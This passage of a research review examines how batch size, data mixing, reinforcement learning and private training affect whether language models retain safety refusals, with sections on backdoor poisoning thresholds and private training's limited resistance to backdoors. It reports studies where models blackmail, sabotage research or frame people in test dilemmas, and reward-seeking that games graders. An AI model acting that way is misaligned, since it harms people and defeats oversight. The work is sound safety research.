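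Some of their most dramatic comparisons used Llama models and changed the learning rate and batch size together. The two right-hand columns are in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on new task | Change in older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
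| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 0.00002 | 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 0.0001 | 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |

These rows show the risk in the usual practice of raising batch size and learning rate together. In the first pair, the batch is 8 times larger and the learning rate is 5 times higher, which falls between the increases given by the square-root rule (2.8 times) and the proportional rule (8 times). Because the learning rate was also five to ten times higher, the rows do not show that large batches cause forgetting.

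This result therefore conflicts with the two earlier studies less than it appears to. Qi and colleagues found that larger batches helped at a learning rate above the recommended one, and Kim and colleagues varied the batch size separately from the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, a larger batch makes training gentler. Joshi and colleagues made training gentler by lowering the learning rate, and a small batch then did no additional harm.

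They also measured how far the parameters had moved from their starting values, using three measures of distance, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. This casts doubt on the simplest version of the safety basin. If there is a basin, its edge must be much closer in some directions than in others. They also note that catastrophic forgetting begins early in training. Long steps near the start may cause most of the damage, which would explain why Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs added little to it.

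There is less evidence about refusals than about forgetting in general, because the batch-size comparison reports the average over all nine abilities, which can hide a loss of safety. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best setting for chemistry lowered the average by only 1.3 points, from 66.1% to 64.8%, but resistance to jailbreaks fell from 32.8% to 24.9%. The best setting for bar-exam training reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the harmful-prompts test from 77.2% to 65.2%. At the highest learning rate, scores on the tests that require free-form answers, including both safety tests, fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 for the multiple-choice tests.

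*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often fine-tuning makes the model less safe. The more common approach adds an average safety loss to the training objective. In the paper's experiments, the method improved performance on the new task and caused fewer safety regressions than weighted averages did.

### Keeping refusals and learning them

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on the same mixture of ordinary examples and refusals. At the start, one model refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses none. With enough training, both would refuse 80% of dangerous requests, and each step moves them 0.1% of the remaining distance to that rate. These figures are invented. The table uses the step counts for one epoch of Alpaca and a fixed learning rate.

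| Batch size | Steps | Refusal rate of the model that began at 100% | Refusal rate of the model that began at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,100 | 81% | 76% |
| 128 | 390 | 94% | 26% |

The larger batch looks safer for the first model and much worse for the second, in both cases because the model has changed less. Kim, Lee and colleagues saw the same combination when they taught OLMo new facts. If the developer raised the learning rate in proportion to batch size, the two rows would be nearly identical. Real forgetting is less steady than this, but the example shows why a developer cannot tell from the results of Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues whether large batches teach refusals well.

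Developers often mix refusals into fine-tuning data to preserve behavior the model already has. Qi and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using safety examples released by Bianchi and colleagues.

| Other training data | Safety examples | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca | 500 | 19.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
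| 100 harmful examples | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% |

Safety examples always helped, but they never brought the rate of harmful responses back to its level before fine-tuning (5.5% in the Alpaca test and 1.8% in the other test). With Alpaca, 250 examples did about as well as 1,000, despite making up only about 0.5% of the data. If dilution had been the main obstacle, 1,000 examples should have done clearly better. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that imitating written refusals may not have the same effect.

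### What the examples contain

The content of safety examples can matter more than their number. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) in which the assistant always behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

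Next, the researchers generated training examples using a system prompt with an added instruction that encouraged openness and careful ethical reasoning, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these examples still avoided the harmful action, but it more often explained why. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

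Just 3 million tokens of a different kind of example did equally well. In these conversations, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader test of misaligned behavior, although the advice resembled the original dilemmas much less than the other training data did.

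The format of safety examples can also limit what a model learns from refusals. When Bianchi and colleagues wrote their examples as questions ("How do I break into a house?") rather than instructions, the model complied with harmful instructions more often, apparently because it had learned to refuse based partly on the form of the request.

The advice data worked as well as the 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and if Kutasov and colleagues used the same batch size for both datasets, it did so with 28 times fewer steps per epoch. Souly and colleagues proposed that backdoors need a minimum number of steps. If safety training has a minimum too, it must therefore depend heavily on what each example teaches. The whole advice dataset would also fill less than a fifth of one of Instella-MoE's 17-million-token pretraining batches, so a developer who fine-tuned with batches that large would get a single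 step from it.

However, these datasets consisted of safety examples, so the experiments do not show how well a model would learn from the same examples if they made up 1% of a mixture. Kutasov and colleagues compared datasets, not batch sizes. None of the fine-tuning studies in this section varied the batch size while training a model on honesty demonstrations or red-team transcripts, or while teaching a model to refuse for the first time. The evidence on batch size in those cases remains indirect.

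### Rare failures in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. It makes several attempts at each prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Here, a rare example is a behavior the model seldom produces, such as inventing a source, and batch size is measured in attempts.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B in this way on truthfulness and similar traits. Each of the 100 training steps used a batch of 512, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The model improved on those traits in new subject areas and on other alignment tests, while two other models improved much less. A batch of 512 can therefore be enough to train truthfulness when most of the prompts test it.

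A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is harder to train away. By the formula in the second section, it appears at least once in about 5% of batches of 512 and 99.9% of batches of 65,536. That formula assumes every attempt is equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that the failure occurs only on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, and that the model fails on a tenth of its attempts at those prompts. The overall failure rate is the same, but now it matters how the developer enlarges the batch.

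| Batch | Chance of a failure, if all prompts are alike | Chance of a failure, if only one prompt in 1,000 triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 prompts × 16 attempts = 512 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 4,096 prompts × 16 attempts = 65,536 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 32 prompts × 2,048 attempts = 65,536 | 99.9% | 3.2% |

More attempts at the same 32 prompts barely help in the last column, because the batch usually doesn't contain the prompt that causes the failure.

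Even when a failure appears, averaging limits its effect on the update. Samyani and Jozdien used GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. It usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 15 attempts get a reward of 1 and one failure gets 0, the failure's score is −3.9 and each success's score is 0.26. In a batch of 512, the failure contributes −3.9/512, or about −0.0076, to the average. Since only 5% of batches contain a failure, the expected contribution per batch is about −0.0004.

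A batch of 65,536 attempts contains 6.6 failures on average, and together they also contribute about −0.0004, so the larger batch gives failures no more weight. They have a small, steady effect instead of an occasional large one, and the calculations for Adam and plain gradient descent in the second section apply. The larger batch also needs 128 times as many attempts per step. Samyani and Jozdien's entire run had 51,200 attempts, fewer than one of these batches, and would contain about five such failures at this rate.

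The correction also depends on the grader detecting the failure. If it gives full marks to an answer with an invented source, the failure can appear in every batch without being corrected. GRPO also gets no training signal from a prompt on which all 16 attempts fail, because they all receive the same reward, so their scores relative to the group average are zero. If the same habit earns extra reward on other prompts, for example because confident answers score well, the average update can strengthen it.

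The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests how slowly training might remove a rare failure. It adapts an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning, from how common they are at the start and how much reward they earn. For the reward itself, the equation is

dR/dt = κησ_R,

where R is the average reward, t is the number of batches, σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, and κη is a constant for the training setup. With this constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the real gains across 318 runs.

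With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 if a failure occurs in half of attempts and 0.01 if it occurs in one of 10,000. The equation therefore predicts that the reward will rise a fiftieth as fast for the rarer failure. It has no separate term for batch size, though the constant could depend on batch size.

By contrast, a rare behavior that earns more reward tends to spread, because each update makes it more common in later batches. *Physics of RL* illustrates this with a toy model of reward-seeking, which is when a model reasons about what its grader will reward. In the toy model, this reasoning can dominate after training, however rare it was at the start, if the tasks are varied enough. A large batch fits more kinds of task into each step, but many small batches can cover just as many over a whole run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with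 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common.

A failure that training penalizes becomes harder to find as it becomes rarer. When it occurs once in 100,000 attempts, it appears in about 48% of batches of 65,536 attempts and 0.5% of batches of 512.

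## Private training: very large batches that limit each example's influence

Differentially private training adds random noise to every update so that no single example can have much effect on the finished model. It needs very large batches to keep that noise from obscuring what the examples have in common, whereas most developers use large batches to train faster. This is the only kind of large-batch training designed to limit what a model learns from rare examples. The experiments used digits, invented facts and planted secrets, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusals.

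### How private training works

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one example barely changes the chance of any outcome. If an outcome has probability P without the example, then its probability with the example is at most

e^ε × P + δ,

and the same limit holds in the other direction. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny extra allowance. At ε = 2, one example can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely.

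The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the program builds the batch gradient. Anil, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, combined it with Adam. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of B examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C.
4. Add up the results, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
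5. Divide by B and pass the result to the optimizer.

Ordinary clipping shortens the whole batch gradient after averaging, so one example with a very large gradient can still determine its direction. DP-SGD limits each example's contribution to the sum to at most C and adds noise with a standard deviation of σC in any given direction. With a σ of 0.614, one example shifts the sum by at most 1.6 standard deviations, whatever the batch size. But if 1,000 examples in the batch have gradients in the same direction, together they can contribute as much as 1,000C, while the noise's standard deviation stays at 0.614C.

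### Why the batches are so large

After division by B, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/B, so the noise vector over all d parameters has a length of about σC√d/B. The length of the averaged clipped gradient is at most C. The table compares these two lengths for a model with a billion parameters and a σ of 0.614.

| Batch size | Noise in each parameter | Length of the noise |
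|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0012C | 38C |
| 8,192 | 0.000075C | 2.4C |
| 517,989 | 0.0000012C | 0.04C |

The table keeps σ fixed, which makes large batches look better than they are. A larger batch uses each example in a greater share of the steps, so the same guarantee may require a higher σ. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) shows that, for a fixed number of epochs, σ has to rise in proportion to √B, so the noise per step falls only as 1/√B. If the learning rate rises in proportion to B, the total noise over the run is the same at every batch size. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, proved a similar result in the limit of infinitely many steps, where a larger batch helps only by reducing ordinary gradient noise. They found that larger batches reduce the total noise even more outside that limit.

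Anil and colleagues showed early on how much larger batches could help private training. They trained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, with batches of up to 2.1 million examples. With the largest batch, it correctly predicted 60.5% of the missing words at ε = 5.36, compared with about 70% for models trained without privacy. With a batch size of 65,536, it predicted only 42.9%, even with a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 10.6). However, every run took 20,000 steps, so the run with the largest batch also processed 32 times as many examples as the run with batches of 65,536.

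Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, kept the amount of data fixed instead, training a 30-million-parameter language model on 600 million tokens. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each batch size. The best batch size was 32 to 64 sequences for non-private training and 1,024 to 4,096 for private training at ε = 8. Above 4,096 the loss rose again, and the run at 16,384 sequences had only 36 steps.

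Gaponov and colleagues also note that the added noise dominates Adam's running average of squared gradients, which makes private Adam behave like plain gradient descent. Every parameter receives the same amount of noise, so Adam divides each update by roughly the same number. This is bad for rare data because Adam loses most of the rescaling that helped it learn rare words in Kunstner and colleagues' experiments.

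Large batches also use compute that could otherwise go toward training a larger model. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best private model for a given amount of compute is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. Past some point, extra compute hardly lowers the loss unless the developer also has more data or accepts a higher ε.

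### VaultGemma

Google built on these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 530 million tokens. That is more than five times the largest batch DeepSeek reports. The run took 100,000 steps, or about four passes through 13 trillion tokens, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. The privacy guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

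To test for memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original text. They found no matches, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount.

The cost in capability was large. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B, from 2019) |
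|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The steepest drop is on TriviaQA, which depends most on individual facts. Gemma 3 had different training data, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which is twice its size but had more similar training data. They asked the models to write Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the real article. The real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the real articles were written after its release.

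No larger language model seems to have been trained privately from scratch in 2026. Sinha has since given a talk on private fine-tuning, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026). *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 80,000 medical texts. A better way of choosing each batch's examples matched the loss of an existing method with a 9% to 39% smaller privacy budget (lower ε).

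### What clipping and noise do to rare groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, separated the effects of clipping and noise. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with about 6,000 images of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8, so each batch of 256 images held two or three 8s. The table shows accuracy on 8s.

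| | No added noise | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 97% | 93% |
| Clipping | 93% | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which had its full set of images, was 99% without clipping or noise and 98% with both. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the digit 8 by 4 percentage points, but together they lowered it by 20.

Gradient lengths help explain this. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for common digits had a length of 11 by the end of training, compared with 110 for the 8s. Clipping cut every gradient to a length of 1, so it shortened the 8s' gradients about ten times as much. The 8s' large gradients could outweigh the noise if they weren't clipped, and if there were no noise, even short gradients could still add up in the parts of the network used only for 8s.

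A larger batch narrowed the gap between common and rare digits. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let ε rise with the batch size, so the result doesn't show that large batches help rare groups at the same level of privacy. Private training failed to learn the digit 8 from only 50 images at any ε below 10.

Rarity only partly explains which groups private training harms. In the same paper, a private model that classified photographs of plants and animals did well on reptiles despite having relatively few pictures of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that, on two census datasets, the minority group did not always lose the most accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes unequal harm to how strong a group's distinguishing features are, how much clipping shortens its gradients, and how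 many examples it has. Refusals may suffer from clipping as well as rarity if they conflict with the model's usual answers, because that would give them large gradients, which clipping shortens most.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for small networks. In its analysis, private training raises error more on unusual examples than on the population as a whole, as expected from Feldman's argument about memorizing rare cases.

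In language models, adding noise does more than clipping to prevent memorization. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on data containing secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) repeated 1 to 50 times. All runs used a batch size of 64. Without protection, Llama-3.2-1B leaked 64% of the secrets repeated ten times. With clipping alone, it leaked almost none of those but all of the secrets repeated 50 times. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping increased leakage of secrets repeated 50 times from 62% to 83%.

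When noise was added to clipping, at ε = 5, none of the models revealed any secrets. But the noise also reduced performance on the tasks the developers wanted the models to learn. Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with both. VaultGemma, which was pretrained privately, revealed 46% of the secrets repeated 50 times after it was fine-tuned without protection, so private pretraining does not protect data that a developer adds later.

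Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it despite the noise. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts that appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. These numbers don't apply to large runs, because the training set had only 580 examples per epoch, too few for any batch to average away much of the noise.

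### From one example to 250

The guarantee covers one example at a time, and it weakens quickly for groups. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, gives the standard bound. If training satisfies (ε, δ) for one example, then for k examples it satisfies

(kε, k·e^(kε)·δ).

The table applies this to VaultGemma.

| Related sequences (k) | Largest increase in an outcome's probability (e^(kε)) | Extra allowance |
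|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 400 times | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 0.0009 |
| 11 | 3.6 billion times | more than 1 |
| 250 | about 10²¹⁷ times | more than 1 |

With 11 or more related sequences, the allowance exceeds 1 and this bound gives no protection. Souly and colleagues' backdoor took 250 documents, which at about 1,680 tokens each would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate example.

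Ganesh points out that the standard bound is loose and gives a method for computing exact ones, but the guarantee still weakens as the group grows. Under the related definition in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), the privacy loss for a group of k examples grows as k², and this is exact for Gaussian noise. For a single noisy sum, giving a group of 250 examples the same protection as one example would take 250 times as much noise.

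A rough calculation suggests that VaultGemma's noise would stop hiding a group of poisoned sequences at about 48 sequences, where their combined push equals the noise. The calculation assumes that every sequence pushes in the same direction with the full length C, under plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. The program draws each sequence about four times, so 250 of them would push a total of about 1,020C. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction adds up to a standard deviation of 0.614C × √100,000, or 194C. The push from 250 sequences is therefore about five times the noise, while the push from one is only 2% of it. A push that stands out from the noise may still be too weak to create a backdoor.

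Private training can protect better in practice than the bound implies. In Noor and colleagues' runs at ε = 5, the bound is useless for a secret repeated 50 times, yet their attacks recovered no such secrets. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) also found that private learners resisted poisoning more than theory predicts, although attacks succeeded once they poisoned enough examples. The evidence on backdoors is less encouraging. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews an early study in which DP-SGD gave some protection against other kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives formal guarantees against backdoors but tests them only on small image datasets.

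An ordinary batch of 500,000 sequences provides none of this protection because it lacks per-example clipping and added noise. In the second section's calculation for Adam, an isolated example moved a parameter that no other example affects by 4.5η at any batch size, where η is the learning rate. With VaultGemma's clipping and noise, the example could move that parameter by at most about 1.6η, and the noise already moves it by about η at every step.

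Private training would limit what a model learns from rare refusals in the same way. Suppose a model trained with VaultGemma's guarantee has a 1% chance of refusing a request about tampering with an insulin pump. Adding one training sequence with such a refusal could raise that chance to at most 7.4%, and adding two could raise it to at most 55%. With three, the guarantee no longer limits the chance, though the model may need far more than three to learn to refuse. But safety examples are rarely private, so a developer can train on them after the private phase, without clipping or noise. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as the later training doesn't use the private data.

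## Placing safety examples in a large-batch mixture

Outside private training, a developer can repeat safety examples, weight them or save them for the end of training. The fine-tuning set from the first section has 1,000 safety examples among 100,000. One epoch on it takes about 781 steps with batches of 128, 98 steps with batches of 1,024 and 12 steps with batches of 8,192. The batches contain an average of 1.3, 10 and 82 safety examples, respectively. With ordinary shuffling, about 565 of the 781 batches of 128 contain a safety example, as does every batch at the two larger sizes.

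The table shows what would change under other arrangements. The third column is the share of the batch average that comes from safety examples, and the last three columns give the number of steps that contain any.

| Arrangement | Times the model sees each example | Share of the average | Steps, B = 128 | Steps, B = 1,024 | Steps, B = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | 1 | 1% | 565 | 98 | 12 |
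| Fixed quota in every batch | 1 | 1% | 781 | 98 | 12 |
| Ten clumps of 100 | 1 | 1% overall | 18 | 10 | 7 |
| Repetition | 5 | 4.8% | 811 | 102 | 13 |
| Loss weight of 5 | 1 | 4.8% | 565 | 98 | 12 |
| Separate phase at the end, same batch size | 1 | 100% in that phase | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate phase at the end, batches of 16 | 1 | 100% in that phase | 63 | 63 | 63 |

At a batch size of 8,192, only the last arrangement allows more than about a dozen steps. It also adds little overhead, because the small batches cover only 1% of the data.

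### Quotas and clumps

A quota helps most when batches are small. At a batch size of 128, shuffling leaves about 28% of batches without a safety example, and a quota of one or two per batch prevents this. At 8,192, the number per batch typically varies by only about 9 around the average of 82, so a quota changes very little. The nearest test comes from speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. In *Rethinking Batch Composition* (2026), models trained on batches balanced by an acoustic feature scored higher than those trained on random batches on all four quality measures across three training runs.

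Clumps usually arise by accident, when a program reads files in their stored order and barely shuffles them. In *scDataset* (2025), classifiers trained on single-cell data read in order had near-chance accuracy, while shuffling small blocks of 16 cells worked as well as fully random sampling. In *Muon Attains $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$ Iteration Complexity under Shuffling* (2026), training with Muon on batches in the same order every epoch worked well if their contents were random, but much worse if the batches came from sorted data. So the contents of each batch seem to matter more than the order of the batches.

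Larger batches break up clumps to some extent. Ten clumps reach 7 of the 12 batches at the largest batch size, but only 18 of the 781 at the smallest. Larger batches can't break up a clump that fills several whole batches.

### Repeating an example or raising its weight

Showing the model an example five times and multiplying its loss by five both raise its share of the average gradient. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent when every step uses the full dataset. With smaller batches, weighting makes the gradient noisier than repetition does. In the one-parameter model from the second section, raising the share of refusals from 1% to 5% by weighting gives about five times as much variance as repetition.

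A translation experiment tested this with 600,000 Romanian sentence pairs alongside 40 to 56 million pairs in another language. The model learned Romanian faster with repetition, though both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. But heavy repetition made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. The proposed remedy is to repeat the rare data heavily at first, then return it to its natural share halfway through training. Across eight languages, this raised a standard translation score by 3.1 points for the rarest languages and lowered it by 0.2 for the most common ones, compared with no repetition.

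At a batch size of 8,192 there is little batch noise, so duplicating examples and upweighting them should push the model in nearly the same direction at each step. The methods still differ in when they apply an individual example's influence. Five copies of a refusal land in about four of the 13 steps, and the model's parameters change between those steps, whereas a weight of five applies the whole push in one step.

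When only safety examples affect a parameter, Adam entirely cancels any extra weight given to those examples. Weighting affects the update when ordinary data pushes the parameter in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of opposing pushes, the average push is toward refusing once refusals make up more than about 2% of the average, which repeating or upweighting them can achieve at any batch size.

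Repeating examples more often also increases memorization. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that repetition reliably increases the amount of training text that someone can extract from a model, and that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize text. Giving examples more weight instead of repeating them may not avoid this, since *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) cites evidence that memorization also depends on how strongly updates concentrate on particular passages.

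How much repetition is too much depends on what the developer repeats. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), 12.6-billion-parameter models each trained on 252 billion tokens. Making ten passes over the data instead of one lowered the average test score from 0.550 to 0.489, and doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. Small fine-tuning sets can tolerate more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models trained repeatedly on small sets of worked reasoning, accuracy on new problems kept rising with more epochs even as validation loss got worse. For the same number of updates, repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting than a single pass over a larger set. A developer who repeats refusals should therefore test refusals directly, because validation loss could indicate the wrong stopping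 point.

### How large a share the rare data needs

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found that a small change in the mixture can determine whether a model learns rare data at all. The researchers mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether the model could recall details such as a person's employer. The table shows the results for a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 biographies, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

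| Biographies' share of the training tokens | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

In a 410-million-parameter model trained on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, recall of the biographies stayed near zero when they made up as much as 30% of the mixture and reached about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training did not make up for a low share. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

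Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, much as Huang and colleagues did for small networks that lose rare puzzles. In Gu's theory, a fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

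Gu and colleagues also varied the batch size, so their experiment is the most direct evidence on batch size and mixing. They used batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences with the same number of passes over the biographies, and the share of biographies had much the same effect at each size. Smaller batches did slightly better at shares of 40% and 80%, which they attribute to the larger number of updates. Larger batches contain more biographies per step, but this did not help, so they conclude that frequency per token matters rather than frequency per step. However, the largest batch was only four times the smallest, and all three sizes apparently used the same learning rate.

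These results seem to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the training data. The results probably differ because a backdoor gives the model only one simple rule to store, while 320,000 biographies can use up a small model's capacity.

Refusals that all teach one rule are closer to the backdoor than to the biographies, so the 30% threshold does not apply to them. At that threshold, each biography made up about one millionth of the data, while 1,000 safety examples that all teach one rule make up 1% of the mixture. If each example taught a separate rule, each rule's share would be 0.001%, only about ten times that of a biography.

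In that case, it may help to teach fewer rules. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture in which biographies made up 20% of the tokens. With all 1.28 million people included, the model recalled 0.4% of the biographical details. When they discarded half of the people and repeated the rest more often, it recalled 37.5% of the details about those who remained. When they discarded only 37.5% of the people, recall was 1.2%. Their results also show that pilot runs can mislead, because a small model can learn nothing from a mixture that works well for a large one.

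### Early, late or throughout

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to add context, and refusals based on the worst pages. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then.

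With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best. Starting from the beginning worked best with a generation method that drops continuations the model itself is likely to flag as harmful. Earlier starts also led to slightly fewer needless refusals under ordinary sampling.

An earlier start also means more safety data, so the experiment does not isolate timing. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest, which is evidence that timing matters too.

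Placing safety examples late in training can be efficient. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. One model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout training at about 1% of the data. Another was trained on 500 million tokens, which made up half of the data in the final 1% of training. After identical fine-tuning, the first model chose the misaligned option in 13.2% of test scenarios and the second in 15.2%. Late placement therefore achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the safety data, although each approach was tested in only one training run and the questions offered just two choices.

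Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tested midtraining, a separate phase between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their data paired safety prompts and ordinary tasks with reasoning that the model had written itself. Attacks on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 22.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on this data and 7.5% of the time after midtraining on the same data. Both runs started from the same pretrained model, so the gain came from the training method rather than its timing. Midtraining counts the loss on every token, including those in the prompt, and other settings may also have differed.

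They also varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. With no unsafe prompts, attacks often succeeded. With only unsafe prompts, no attacks succeeded, but needless refusals rose sharply and the model became less useful. A share of 25% gave the best balance. These results are a reason to include ordinary requests in a late safety phase. With three ordinary examples for every safety example, the phase in the planning example would take 250 steps at a batch size of 16.

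Later training also affects how well a model retains what it learned from safety examples. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their midtrained model on general data alone, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model without midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested later data that contradicted the earlier training. They used 190 million tokens to teach GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, to follow a charter when assigning ships to trade routes. After fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed, the model followed the charter in 90% of conflicts between the two. When 164 of the 8,192 examples instead favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts, but in ordinary conversation it endorsed the charter about as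 often as it did without those 164 examples.

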